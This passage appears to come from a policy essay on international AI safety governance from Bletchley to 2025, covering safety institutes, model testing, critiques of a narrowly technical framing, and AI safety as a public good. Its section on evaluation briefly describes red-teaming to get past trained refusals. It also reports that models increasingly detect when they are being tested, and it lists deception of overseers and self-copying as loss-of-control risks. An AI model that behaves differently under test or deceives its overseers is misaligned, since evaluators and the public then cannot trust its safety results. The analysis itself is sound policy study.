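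The best defence of the narrow agenda is diplomatic, since governments that will never agree about surveillance or free speech may still share a fear of engineered diseases. In a press release on the first day, the UK government (2023) emphasised that it had brought together the United States, China and the EU. According to its summary as chair, many participants thought frontier risks required countries to work with others outside their usual groupings, including those whose views and interests differed from their own.

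This argument has some merit, but less than it first appears. G20 leaders, including China's and America's, had already welcomed a much broader set of AI principles in 2019. At Bletchley, China also endorsed the paragraph on human rights and privacy, so breadth alone did not keep it away. Vague words about rights commit a government to very little, and China might have refused anything firmer. But a narrow agenda did not secure firm commitments from China either. China was not among the participants when the summit moved on to practical cooperation on its second day.

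### An institute, a testing agreement and a report

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in the 2 November agreement on testing as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, along with the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit but were not part of this agreement.

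Governments planned to build up their own ability to test frontier models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. They would share results with other countries where they could do so securely. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. In its announcement, the UK government called this "a move away" from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

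That was a real change from the White House commitments of July, under which companies arranged the testing of their own models. But the participants took on no legal duty, and they did not settle what should happen if a government's testers found something alarming, so the agreement left a company free to release the model anyway.

Britain's testers would work at a new AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the government's £100 million taskforce on large models. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. They promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Its first evaluations would cover four areas:

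- Dual-use abilities, such as helping someone to carry out a cyberattack, make a weapon or run a large disinformation campaign.
- Effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased answers, discrimination and damage to democracy.
- The strength of a model's safeguards, which the institute would test by attacking them.
- Abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving the people in charge or making copies of itself.

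This remit was wider than the summit's agenda. On paper, it had included bias from the beginning, so when ministers renamed the institute in February 2025 and ruled out a focus on bias, they seemed to be changing more than its name. Donelan's foreword warns that AI could upset labour markets and "concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", but neither danger is among the four areas.

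The institute had no power to regulate or to block a release, and ministers said it would not certify any system as safe. It depended on companies for access to their models. They had promised this access to the taskforce, and the government hoped they would extend it to the institute.

On 1 November Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, announced an American AI Safety Institute in a speech in London, published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts the US and UK institutes among the summit's major tangible results.

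The summit's other lasting product was a scientific report. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that Britain had commissioned Bengio to lead an independent international review of what frontier AI could do and how dangerous it was. His team would summarise existing research, advised by a panel of representatives from the countries at the summit, and would make no policy recommendations. Britain also joined Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others in an £80 million programme for AI in Africa that aimed mostly to spread the technology's benefits.

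Participants did discuss tougher rules. Several thought that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Some suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, with "gates" it must pass before release. Another suggestion was that officials should start testing models during training. Others wanted any AI in critical infrastructure to have an off-switch that could not fail. The British summary records all of these as ideas to take up again at later summits.

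The summit favoured a narrow set of measures, choosing testing, research and published company policies over licences, liability or bans. But this was as true for catastrophic risks as for any others. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* reports that 25 leading AI scientists complained in the journal *Science* in May 2024 that governments had still done too little about the technology's dangers. If a fixation on catastrophe had been crowding out strong rules against present harms, one would expect to find strong rules against catastrophe. A general reluctance to regulate a fast-growing industry explains the record better.

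### The open letter and the communique

On 30 October, before the summit began, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners protested in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the campaign group Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which defends digital rights, coordinated the letter. Signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, the International Trade Union Confederation, Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn) reproduces most of the text.

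One of their two complaints was that the summit was preoccupied with remote "existential risks" from systems built by the same corporations that now wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that algorithms were already getting people fired, lenders were profiling applicants by postcode, police were using discredited software to predict crime, and a handful of companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses. Dealing with these problems, they argued, would also lay the foundations for managing future ones.

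The letter also called the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and demanded that they be included as equals. The TUC's Kate Bell said the future of AI should not be left to "tech bros and politicians".

The government answered the first complaint by saying that other forums were dealing with those harms. It answered the second by saying that the discussion had to be small to be useful, and that it had consulted more widely beforehand. It had held official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK. Donelan had met civil society groups, and the public could ask her questions on LinkedIn and ask one of the summit's organisers questions on X.

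The need to keep the meeting small explains why most people were left out, but not why the guest list included 40 industry organisations and no union. A summit on what frontier developers should do clearly needed OpenAI and Google, but the list also included Sony, Salesforce and Samsung. None of the government's four official partners represented workers either. The charge that Big Tech dominated the summit is harder to prove from the guest list, since companies made up only a third of the entries. It fits the second day's testing agreement better, since all the named participants were governments or companies.

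Marsh, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that attendance matters even when a meeting makes no binding decisions, because attention is a form of power and some groups already have plenty. Technology companies had spent €113 million lobbying the EU in the previous year, while one of the main philanthropic funds for European groups working on AI and rights provided roughly €2 million a year. Marsh thought governments should use their summits to offset this imbalance. He also saw some good in the testing agreement, which could help check whether companies were meeting the standards in the EU's forthcoming AI Act.

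Twelve summit participants made a more detailed criticism in the Center for Democracy & Technology's (CDT's) *UK AI Safety Summit Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), dated 1 November. Some signed for organisations and others for themselves. The signatories included CDT itself, Schaake, and Alondra Nelson, who had co-written "AI safety on whose terms?". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed, so the criticism did not come from only one camp.

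The signatories set out three priorities for any new institutes. First, researchers should study AI where people use it as well as in laboratories, and should be willing to ask whether AI is the right tool for a task. Second, they should be unambiguously independent of industry, because companies cannot "mark their own homework", and regulators and researchers should set the terms of their own access to data. Third, governments should not use the need for more research as a reason to delay. The signatories argued that a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy and competition already justified mandatory testing and transparency, legal liability, ways for people to get redress, and regulators with the power to punish. They pointed out that aircraft and car makers still innovate under such rules.

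This criticism is harder to answer by pointing to other forums, because most of these rules would also help against frontier risks. A developer that is liable for damage has a reason to be careful about both bias and bioweapons. The organisers did not reject the idea of regulation. Donelan's roundtable concluded that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate", and ministers presented the institute's research as a way to inform later regulation, though they gave no date for it. The institute did not get the independence the signatories asked for, since it had to rely on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tested.

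The signatories admitted that they were "a limited few" and could not speak for everyone whom AI affected. The AI Fringe, a parallel series of public events in London and around the country from 30 October to 3 November, tried to fill that gap by bringing together universities, charities and companies to discuss subjects outside the summit's scope. Connected by Data used it to run a People's Panel of 11 members of the public, who spent four days attending sessions, trying out AI tools and questioning experts, and then wrote seven recommendations. These included retraining workers, possibly from a fund that employers would pay into, and giving AI systems something like an aircraft's black box so that investigators could find out what had gone wrong. Panel members asked why Britain was not planning stronger binding laws like the EU's.

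Eleven people cannot represent a country, and the panel's organisers did not claim they could. But they showed that consulting people with no background in AI took less than a week and produced ideas, such as the training fund, that the summit had not considered. The Fringe had no formal part in the summit, so nobody at Bletchley had to respond to these ideas. The critics' case is strongest on participation, but the focus on safety is hardly to blame for who was left out. The idea of AI safety does not rule out inviting a union, and a government holding a summit on AI ethics could have drawn up much the same guest list.

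The Fringe's report also has a chapter from industry, which urged the government to put public concerns about present-day AI first while still planning for existential risks.

### Harris's speech and Biden's order

Harris spoke at the US embassy on the summit's first day. She accepted that AI-made bioweapons and large-scale cyberattacks could endanger humanity and called for global action against them. She described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit fake photographs, and about the family of a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that a definition of AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

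Wang takes the speech as a challenge to the summit's main framing, a way of asking "safety for whom?" People who talk of extinction treat everyone as equally at risk, whereas a wrongful arrest happens to a particular person. One can object that Harris was using "existential" in two senses. Losing health cover may ruin or end a person's life, but a government may reasonably treat a danger to one life differently from a danger to eight billion. However, her argument needs only the premise that harm on a smaller scale can still be grave enough to demand action now, so it doesn't depend on the double meaning.

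The British organisers could agree with all of this and still say that Bletchley was the wrong place for it. Harris did not really contradict them, since she attended the summit the next day, but her announcements covered more. Besides the American institute, they included planned rules for the US government's own use of AI, a pledge by 30 countries on responsible military AI, and $200 million from ten philanthropies for work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. She also called the voluntary commitments of July only a first step, because without regulation some technology companies "choose to prioritize profit" over the public.

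President Biden's executive order, signed two days before her speech, was as broad as her definition. Besides its sections on workers and civil rights, it required AI developers to give the government their safety test results and set up a national programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. According to Wang, it also covered biosecurity and the monitoring of foreigners who train AI models. In the same week, two allied governments led with the word "safe", but Britain produced a narrow agenda and the United States a very broad one. The comparison is a little unfair to Britain, since an order to a whole government ought to cover more than a two-day meeting, but it shows that governments could use the word without leaving workers out.

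Brian Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, argued in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that the breadth of "safe AI" was itself a problem. In his account, politicians liked the term because it appealed to both camps. People worried about catastrophe got rules for frontier models, and people worried about present harms got provisions on housing, work and education, but neither got a challenge to the political economy of AI, meaning who owns it, who profits and who has power over whom. Chen expected the result to be a bureaucracy of standards and reports that would do nothing about the constant surveillance and the weak position of workers that, in his view, make AI profitable.

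His main evidence is a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War the Truman administration promised to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described this as a right to safety from "lawless violence". That wording made violence within the law look acceptable. Reformers who had wanted to end racial violence ended up arguing over police procedure, and the resulting modernised police forces helped fill America's prisons. Chen fears that critics of AI will likewise be left with only audits and risk assessments. An auditor might certify that the retail chain's hiring software treats men and women alike, and nobody would ask whether the chain should be collecting so much data on applicants or whether its staff should have a say.

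The Bletchley papers partly support Chen. British officials described the concentration of market power in their discussion paper, and participants discussed monopolies at the summit, but neither the Declaration nor the new institute's list of evaluations covered the subject. The parallel with policing is weaker support because it shows only that a safety frame can mislead reformers. Blaming the frame here would require evidence that governments were ready to confront the power of AI companies until they began to talk about safety. The OECD's 2019 ethical principles had no heading for ownership or bargaining power either.

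## Safety institutes and model testing, 2024 to early 2025

At the Bletchley summit, governments and companies agreed that officials should help test frontier models. Over the next fifteen months, they decided who would do the testing and what companies would promise, and an international group of experts wrote a shared assessment of the risks. Model evaluation became the main work of the new government safety institutes.

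### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, adding innovation and inclusivity to the theme of safety. But the leaders who agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) came from the same ten countries and the EU that had joined the Bletchley testing agreement. A larger group of 27 nations promised to work out shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

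Sixteen companies also made voluntary commitments, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
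- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one
- in the extreme, not develop or release a model at all if it could not bring the risks down
- publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit of February 2025.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model went further than the White House commitments of July 2023. But each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate". Each company also had to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public took part in assessing its risks, so a company that consulted none of them could meet this requirement by saying so.

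The commitments mention the setting in which people use a model and research on risks to society, but the frameworks cover only severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) gives the industry's reasons, arguing that frameworks are most valuable where a frontier model makes a danger worse than existing tools already do and where the damage to public safety or security could be severe. Hiring software that marks women down for career gaps would meet neither condition, since much older software can do the same and the harm does not threaten public safety or security. This is a reasonable way to limit the scope of one document, but it leaves harms like biased hiring for someone else to address.

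Nobody could enforce the companies' commitments. At Bletchley, four big developers had agreed to let the British institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but told reporters that governments would "obviously" have to add regulation. The number of signatories later rose to 20, by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's count.

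### A network of technical organisations

Leaders in Seoul also planned a network of safety institutes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) calls for "interdisciplinary" evidence and lists monitoring AI harms and safety incidents among the steps countries might take together.

Officials from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was the only African member. In its mission statement, the network (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" and gave them four priorities: research on advanced AI, common ways of testing it, shared ways of interpreting the results, and helping more countries take part. The statement dropped the word "interdisciplinary" and the monitoring of harms.

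The leaders' broad plan became a narrower programme once technical bodies took charge of it, which is the kind of change one would expect if a safety framing narrows policy. However, testers are bound to specialise, and a mission statement is a short document. The change affected the range of expertise more than the range of countries, since the network promised to involve countries "at all levels of development".

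### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned a scientific report at Bletchley. Bengio's team published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit and the full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) in January 2025. Its 96 contributors included nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. They had full control of the text, although the British safety institute provided the secretariat (UK government, 2025).

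The first edition of the Report covers more than catastrophe, though critics sometimes describe the Report as a document about catastrophe. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer harms than the first.

| Chapters on | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Much the same |
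| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already had sections on bias, jobs, market concentration, the environment and privacy. Computer Weekly pointed out that the first full edition also discussed "ghost work", the insecure and mostly hidden labour that people in poorer countries do to support AI development.

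Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the evidence is thinnest and a careful review is most useful. They leave broader concerns to other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel. British officials had defended the Bletchley agenda in much the same way. This explanation doesn't fit bias well, because Bengio's team had reported a year earlier that researchers were still discovering subtler forms of it.

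The first edition covered a much narrower range of remedies than of harms. Its last part, "Technical approaches to risk management", has headings on assessing risks, training more trustworthy models, monitoring them and protecting privacy by technical means. None is about competition or employment, even though an earlier chapter explains why a few companies dominate the market. The 2026 edition calls this part "Risk management" and adds a section on making society more resilient, so it covers a somewhat wider set of remedies than the first edition, though fewer harms.

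### How a model evaluation works

An evaluation needs a specific worry to start from. "The model spreads falsehoods" is too vague to measure, but testers can check whether a model invents a polling station when a voter asks where to go, to use an example from Bengio's team. They then work through roughly these steps:

1. They choose tasks that stand in for the danger. To study cyberattacks, for instance, they might ask the model to break into a practice computer. A fixed set of such tasks is called a benchmark.
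2. They try to get the model's best performance, perhaps by giving it software tools or more attempts. Otherwise a low score may only show that the testers set the model up badly.
3. They score the results and compare them with those of earlier models or human experts.
4. They attack the safeguards. In this exercise, called red-teaming, people or other AI models look for wording that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.
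5. The developer compares the findings with its thresholds, and decides whether to release the model, add protections or hold it back.

Field tests come closer to real life. In an "uplift" study, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it, and the difference in their results shows how much the model adds. Long-term assessments are the slowest, and follow a system's effects on people and institutions.

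In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institutes assessed how much the models could help with weapons, hacking and software engineering, and relied mainly on standard industry benchmarks, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay.

Testers' findings depend on how much access the developer gives them. Many can only send a model questions and read its answers, which is known as black-box access. They can't look inside the model or retrain it. If it refuses a dangerous request, they may not learn whether it could have answered, unless the developer lends them a version without the trained refusals, as developers sometimes do. Developers have sometimes given outside testers only a few days with a new model. Companies have little incentive to offer more access, because providing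 it takes time and may expose trade secrets. Researchers have proposed secure facilities where testers could examine the whole model without copying it, and legal "safe harbours" that would stop companies from suing or banning people for testing in good faith.

### What a test cannot show

Bengio's team acknowledges the limits of model testing. A model may do well on a benchmark because the answers were in its training data, and small changes in the wording of a question can change its score. Success on a test also may not carry over to the job, so a model that passes the bar exam can still write poor legal briefs.

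Red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it has none. Users have found ways around the safeguards of chatbots that developers tested extensively before release. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

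Better tests might reduce those problems. A harder problem is that the amount of harm depends on who uses a model, for what, and what happens next. Nobody can work out the harm from a test score without guessing how the model will be used, and a general-purpose model has countless uses. Effects on jobs or on people's thinking take years to appear and have many causes besides AI. Bengio's team therefore calls for field studies, a wider range of experts and the involvement of affected communities. It also criticises a "build-then-test" culture, in which developers look for hazards after making the model, whereas engineers in other industries start at the design stage.

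### Roel Dobbe's system safety critique

According to the claim that a safety framing narrows policy to technical problems, officials who treat safety as a property of models will rely on people who can test models and favour remedies that change models. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made this argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a week after the Report came out.

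Dobbe draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who counts operators, managers and work instructions as parts of a system along with its software. The Report's glossary defines a "system" as one or more models combined with other components, such as an interface or a content filter, and leaves out people. The glossary defines safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe argues that these definitions hide some remedies, such as staff training, new procedures or a decision not to use AI at all.

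On this account, the Report confuses safety with reliability, which a single component can have. Reliability is not enough for safety, because a malicious user can use an accurate face-recognition system to persecute a minority efficiently. It is also not always necessary. Weather models often get forecasts wrong, but aircraft fly safely because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

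Both could happen in a hypothetical benefits office that receives 50,000 claims a month and uses a language model to check whether claimants have sent the right documents. The model has passed tests for dangerous abilities and bias. In its first month it flags 1,000 claims for missing documents, all correctly. A flag stops payment until the claimant answers a message in an online account. One in ten of these claimants doesn't see the message in time, for example because they are in hospital or have no internet at home, so 100 households go without money for rent. Caseworkers used to phone people in this position, but the office cut their jobs when it bought the software.

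The office could prevent the harm by continuing to pay claimants while it waits for the document and by having someone telephone them. With those rules in place, the model could wrongly flag another 500 claims and waste a good deal of staff time without leaving anyone unable to pay rent. Nothing is wrong with the model, and retraining it would not help. A field test in the office might have revealed the problem, but a laboratory test before release could not have, because the developer doesn't know which offices will use the model or what rules they will apply.

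Dobbe also objects that the Report's discussion of "unintended harm" concentrates on what users intend. Once developers know that a model makes certain mistakes, those mistakes are foreseeable, whatever the user intended. If the focus stays on users' intentions, people tend to blame whoever was nearest, which in the benefits office would probably be the last remaining caseworker. Scholars call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

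The critique's boldest claim is that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Engineers derive safety requirements from a particular setting, and a general-purpose model has none. Software is also subject to what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Programmers aren't limited by their material the way bridge designers are limited by steel, so they can keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the software should do. Dobbe concludes that many safety-critical services would do better with simpler models built for one purpose.

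This goes further than the argument allows. If safety belongs to whole systems, a general-purpose model is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. A hospital might build a safe system around one, as airlines have done with unreliable forecasts, though it would be harder because the model can go wrong in many more ways. Catastrophic misuse is a bigger difficulty. A benefits office has managers who can change its rules, but nobody manages the place where a stranger tries to make a weapon, so safety there depends a good deal on what the model will and won't do.

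Dobbe also agrees with the Report more than the title of the critique suggests. Bengio's team recommended a system safety approach, though Dobbe points out that the executive summary omits this. The 2026 edition lists Dobbe among its reviewers. That year, Singapore's safety institute also published advice for the network on testing whole AI systems, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The advice covers realistic settings and how people interact with a system. It is unclear whether testers would also examine an office's payment rules.

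### What to protect, who should do it, how and where

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay builds on Dobbe's work and examines four aspects of official frameworks for managing AI risk: what they protect, who manages the risk, with which methods, and when they step in.

The frameworks cover rights, safety, democracy and the environment, but they mostly leave the work to the companies that develop and use AI. The methods they list include audits, impact assessments and public consultation, but according to the essay, the British and American institutes have drifted towards testing models, often with methods that industry developed. NIST, the American standards agency, published a framework in 2023 that dealt with whole organisations, and its later work concentrated on technical guidance for developers. If this is right, policy narrowed after officials had written down their broad principles,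 mainly in which methods were used and who took part.

The US government could test models in one office and still examine their uses in another. Under President Biden, the White House told federal agencies to assess particular uses of AI, including the people and procedures involved, and to consult those affected. The Trump administration issued new guidance along the same lines.

The essay uses the example of sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent. AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce. Developers can remove such images from their training data, and the essay considers them well placed to test whether a model will generate new ones. Payment companies can also cut off websites that sell the images, search engines can stop listing them, and a 2025 federal law makes platforms take the images down when a victim asks. Organisations that work with victims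 know best which images to remove. Model evaluations therefore address only part of the problem.

The essay concludes from this that officials should start from the harm, map everything that contributes to it, and give each task to whoever has the right mix of independence, expertise, practical capacity and ability to represent the people affected. Companies usually have the capacity and much of the expertise, but are weak on independence. The essay accepts that model evaluations are necessary. Supporters of testing reply that fixing a model protects people in every later use, which matters most when the model has millions of users. That is a good reason to test models first, but it doesn't justify relying on model testing alone.

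### Is safety a technical problem?

Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who helped write both editions of the Report, thinks the field should treat safety as a permanent problem for institutions. He argues that aligning AI with its operators' intentions would be enough only if the operators were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if no disaster could arise from the combined effects of AI across society.

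Casper compares AI to nuclear technology. Reactors reliably produce electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities, so in that sense engineers have solved nuclear "alignment", but the world remains in danger of nuclear war because of how states behave. Casper expects powerful AI to spread similarly and to reach some careless or malicious developers. Better alignment could then make things worse by speeding up progress and giving these developers more obedient tools. On this view, the priorities would be capable regulators, openness and accountability in companies, and preparation for disasters. Casper also suspects that companies like the technical framing because it leads the public to fear AI rather than the firms that control it.

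Other alignment researchers replied that Casper had misdescribed them. One argued that hardly anyone in the field believes technical work is sufficient, and that its best-known figures talk constantly about governance and the race between companies. Large funders and career advisers also support policy work. These researchers do believe that technical work is necessary. By analogy, inventing containment for dangerous viruses was not a mistake just because some laboratories study them without adequate containment. Casper agreed that solutions should exist, and said the complaint was about proportion, especially at the frontier companies.

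Others may concede more to Casper but reply that machines far more capable than people would transform institutions within a few decades, so today's political difficulties matter mainly until then, and much of what decides the outcome is technical. People who expect this have good reason to put alignment first, while those who expect AI to spread gradually through existing institutions have good reason to side with Casper. They disagree largely about the future of AI, which neither the Report nor a model evaluation can settle.

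The published research suggests that the field was never as preoccupied with extinction as its reputation implies. *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, covers 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Kasirzadeh reports in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that very few of them dealt explicitly with extinction. The rest concentrated on engineering problems and cybersecurity, and about two-thirds of all the papers proposed or tested a specific way of reducing risk.

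This is good evidence against the charge that safety researchers care only about catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence against Dobbe's criticism, since a field full of engineering papers can still be too technical. The sample also leaves out work that wasn't peer reviewed, including posts on the web forums where much of the alignment community publishes, and it ends just as governments were setting up their institutes.

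Kasirzadeh wants AI safety to learn from older industries, for instance by keeping a confidential database of near misses, as aviation does. One objection is that repairs to today's systems won't work on a superintelligent one. The reply is that aircraft inspection also began simply and improved through decades of failures. The comparison is weakest for extinction, because aviation learned by investigating its crashes and nobody would be left to investigate an extinction. It fits the benefits office much better, provided somebody collects reports from the 100 households.

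## The case for safety as a public good, 2024 to 2025

The best argument for putting safety first is that safety is a public good, so companies and countries acting in their own interest will spend too little on it. In September 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists asked governments to treat AI safety as a public good.

### The Venice statement

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, were among the scientists who met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warned that loss of control over AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. It asked states to cooperate on safety even while competing over what AI can do.

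The statement called on states to set up an international body through which national authorities would register models, report incidents and plan for emergencies. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe, before releasing it, and independent auditors would check their work. Governments, philanthropists and companies would also fund independent research on safety and on ways to verify what developers and other states say about their systems. One published text says this funding should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development, while the version Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* says a third.

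The statement covers as narrow a range of harms as the Bletchley agenda, dealing with catastrophe and not discussing discrimination or jobs. But it proposes much stronger rules than the commitments companies had made in Seoul that May. States would make testing compulsory, and could stop a company from releasing a very capable model until independent experts approved its safety case. Despite focusing almost entirely on catastrophe, the scientists also asked for more than laboratory tests. They thought that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, and that safety cases for the most advanced systems should cover the developer's incentives and lines of accountability.

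No government had to act on any of this. According to the organisers' own announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements when forming policy. Gardels, whose Berggruen Institute hosted the meeting, compares it to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the cold war helped prepare for nuclear treaties.

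### What makes something a public good

The following March, sixteen researchers from Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere studied the idea in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025). They define a public good as something available to all that one person can use without leaving less for others. The economist Scott Barrett, writing in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of star-gazing. If a town dims its street lamps, everyone nearby gets a better view of the meteors, whether or not they helped make the change.

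Many valuable things have only one of these features. Fishing boats can't easily keep each other out of the open ocean, but each catch leaves fewer fish for the rest. One person reading a subscription journal doesn't stop others from reading it, but the publisher can lock out anyone who hasn't paid. Economists call such a journal a club good.

Blomquist and colleagues compare AI safety with a stable climate and the control of disease. A country that cuts its emissions can't keep the benefit within its borders, and an outbreak in one country can spread to all the others. Markets supplied too little protection in both cases, since fossil fuels still dominate and Covid-19 vaccines were distributed unequally.

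Blomquist and colleagues draw a different lesson from nuclear safety and suggest building AI safety up from national and regional rules. Nuclear safety began with national regulators, and the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to reforms in the United States before it contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in much the same way. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that describing a problem as global from the start can make it less clear who has to deal with it.

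### Ten states and a testing programme

A made-up example shows why states might fail to supply something they all want. Ten states would each gain £1 billion from a £6 billion programme that tests frontier models and publishes the results. Any state that paid for it alone would lose £5 billion, so none does. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays £600 million and comes out £400 million ahead.

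Barrett's general condition is that the total benefit (here 10) is greater than the cost (6), which is greater than the benefit to any single state (1). He expects states to manage this in many cases, but they have to coordinate, as European countries did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN.

Coordination is difficult because each state would do even better by letting the others pay, which economists call free-riding. If one state leaves, the remaining nine pay about 0.67 each and still gain 0.33, while the one that left gains the full 1. The programme can survive three departures, after which each of the seven remaining states gains only 0.14. If a fourth leaves, the other six pay 1 each to receive 1 and have no reason to continue.

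The nine could threaten to cancel the programme unless the tenth state paid, but each would lose 0.33 by cancelling it, and the tenth state knows this. Barrett sees the same weakness in the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that other countries went ahead with after the United States refused to join. National governments avoid the problem by taxing people, but no world government exists to tax states.

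A penalty works better if the states imposing it don't have to give up the good themselves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that states already refuse flights from places not certified by the UN's civil aviation body, and suggests similar restrictions on importing AI. The Venice scientists likewise proposed making market access depend on meeting safety standards.

Sometimes one state gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it. If one of the ten gained 7 from the testing programme, it would be better off even after paying the whole cost, and the others would benefit without paying. Barrett thinks this happened with polio vaccines, where the benefit to the United States alone justified developing them. The British and American safety institutes partly fit this pattern, since two governments paid for tests that could protect users anywhere. Blomquist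 and colleagues think the great powers might supply some AI safety in this way, but warn that acting separately could also speed up the race between them.

### Total effort, best shot and weakest link

In the ten-state example it doesn't matter whose money pays for the tests, but for other public goods it matters a great deal who makes the effort. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains this with a city's defences. Safety depends on total effort if a wall's strength comes from all the builders' work added together, on the weakest link if attackers will climb over the lowest stretch, and on the best shot if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

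Suppose three AI developers put 2, 5 and 8 units of effort into safety. The total is 15, the best shot is 8 and the weakest link is 2. If the most careful developer raises its effort from 8 to 10, the total rises to 17 and the best shot to 10, but the weakest link is still 2.

| | Closest type | Why | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Best shot | One team's discovery can serve every developer | Concentrated funding, then publication |
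| Testing | Total effort | Each tester covers different languages, uses and attacks | Shared costs and common methods |
| Safe deployment | Weakest link | One poorly protected model may be all an attacker needs | Minimum rules for everyone, with help for those who struggle to meet them |

These matches are approximate. Much research also depends on total effort, because it advances in small steps that add up. Testing is closer to a best shot when the aim is to find one particular flaw, because only one tester has to find it. Deployment is a weakest-link problem mainly for misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors release vulnerable systems. With ordinary errors, by contrast, most patients are protected if most hospitals use AI carefully.

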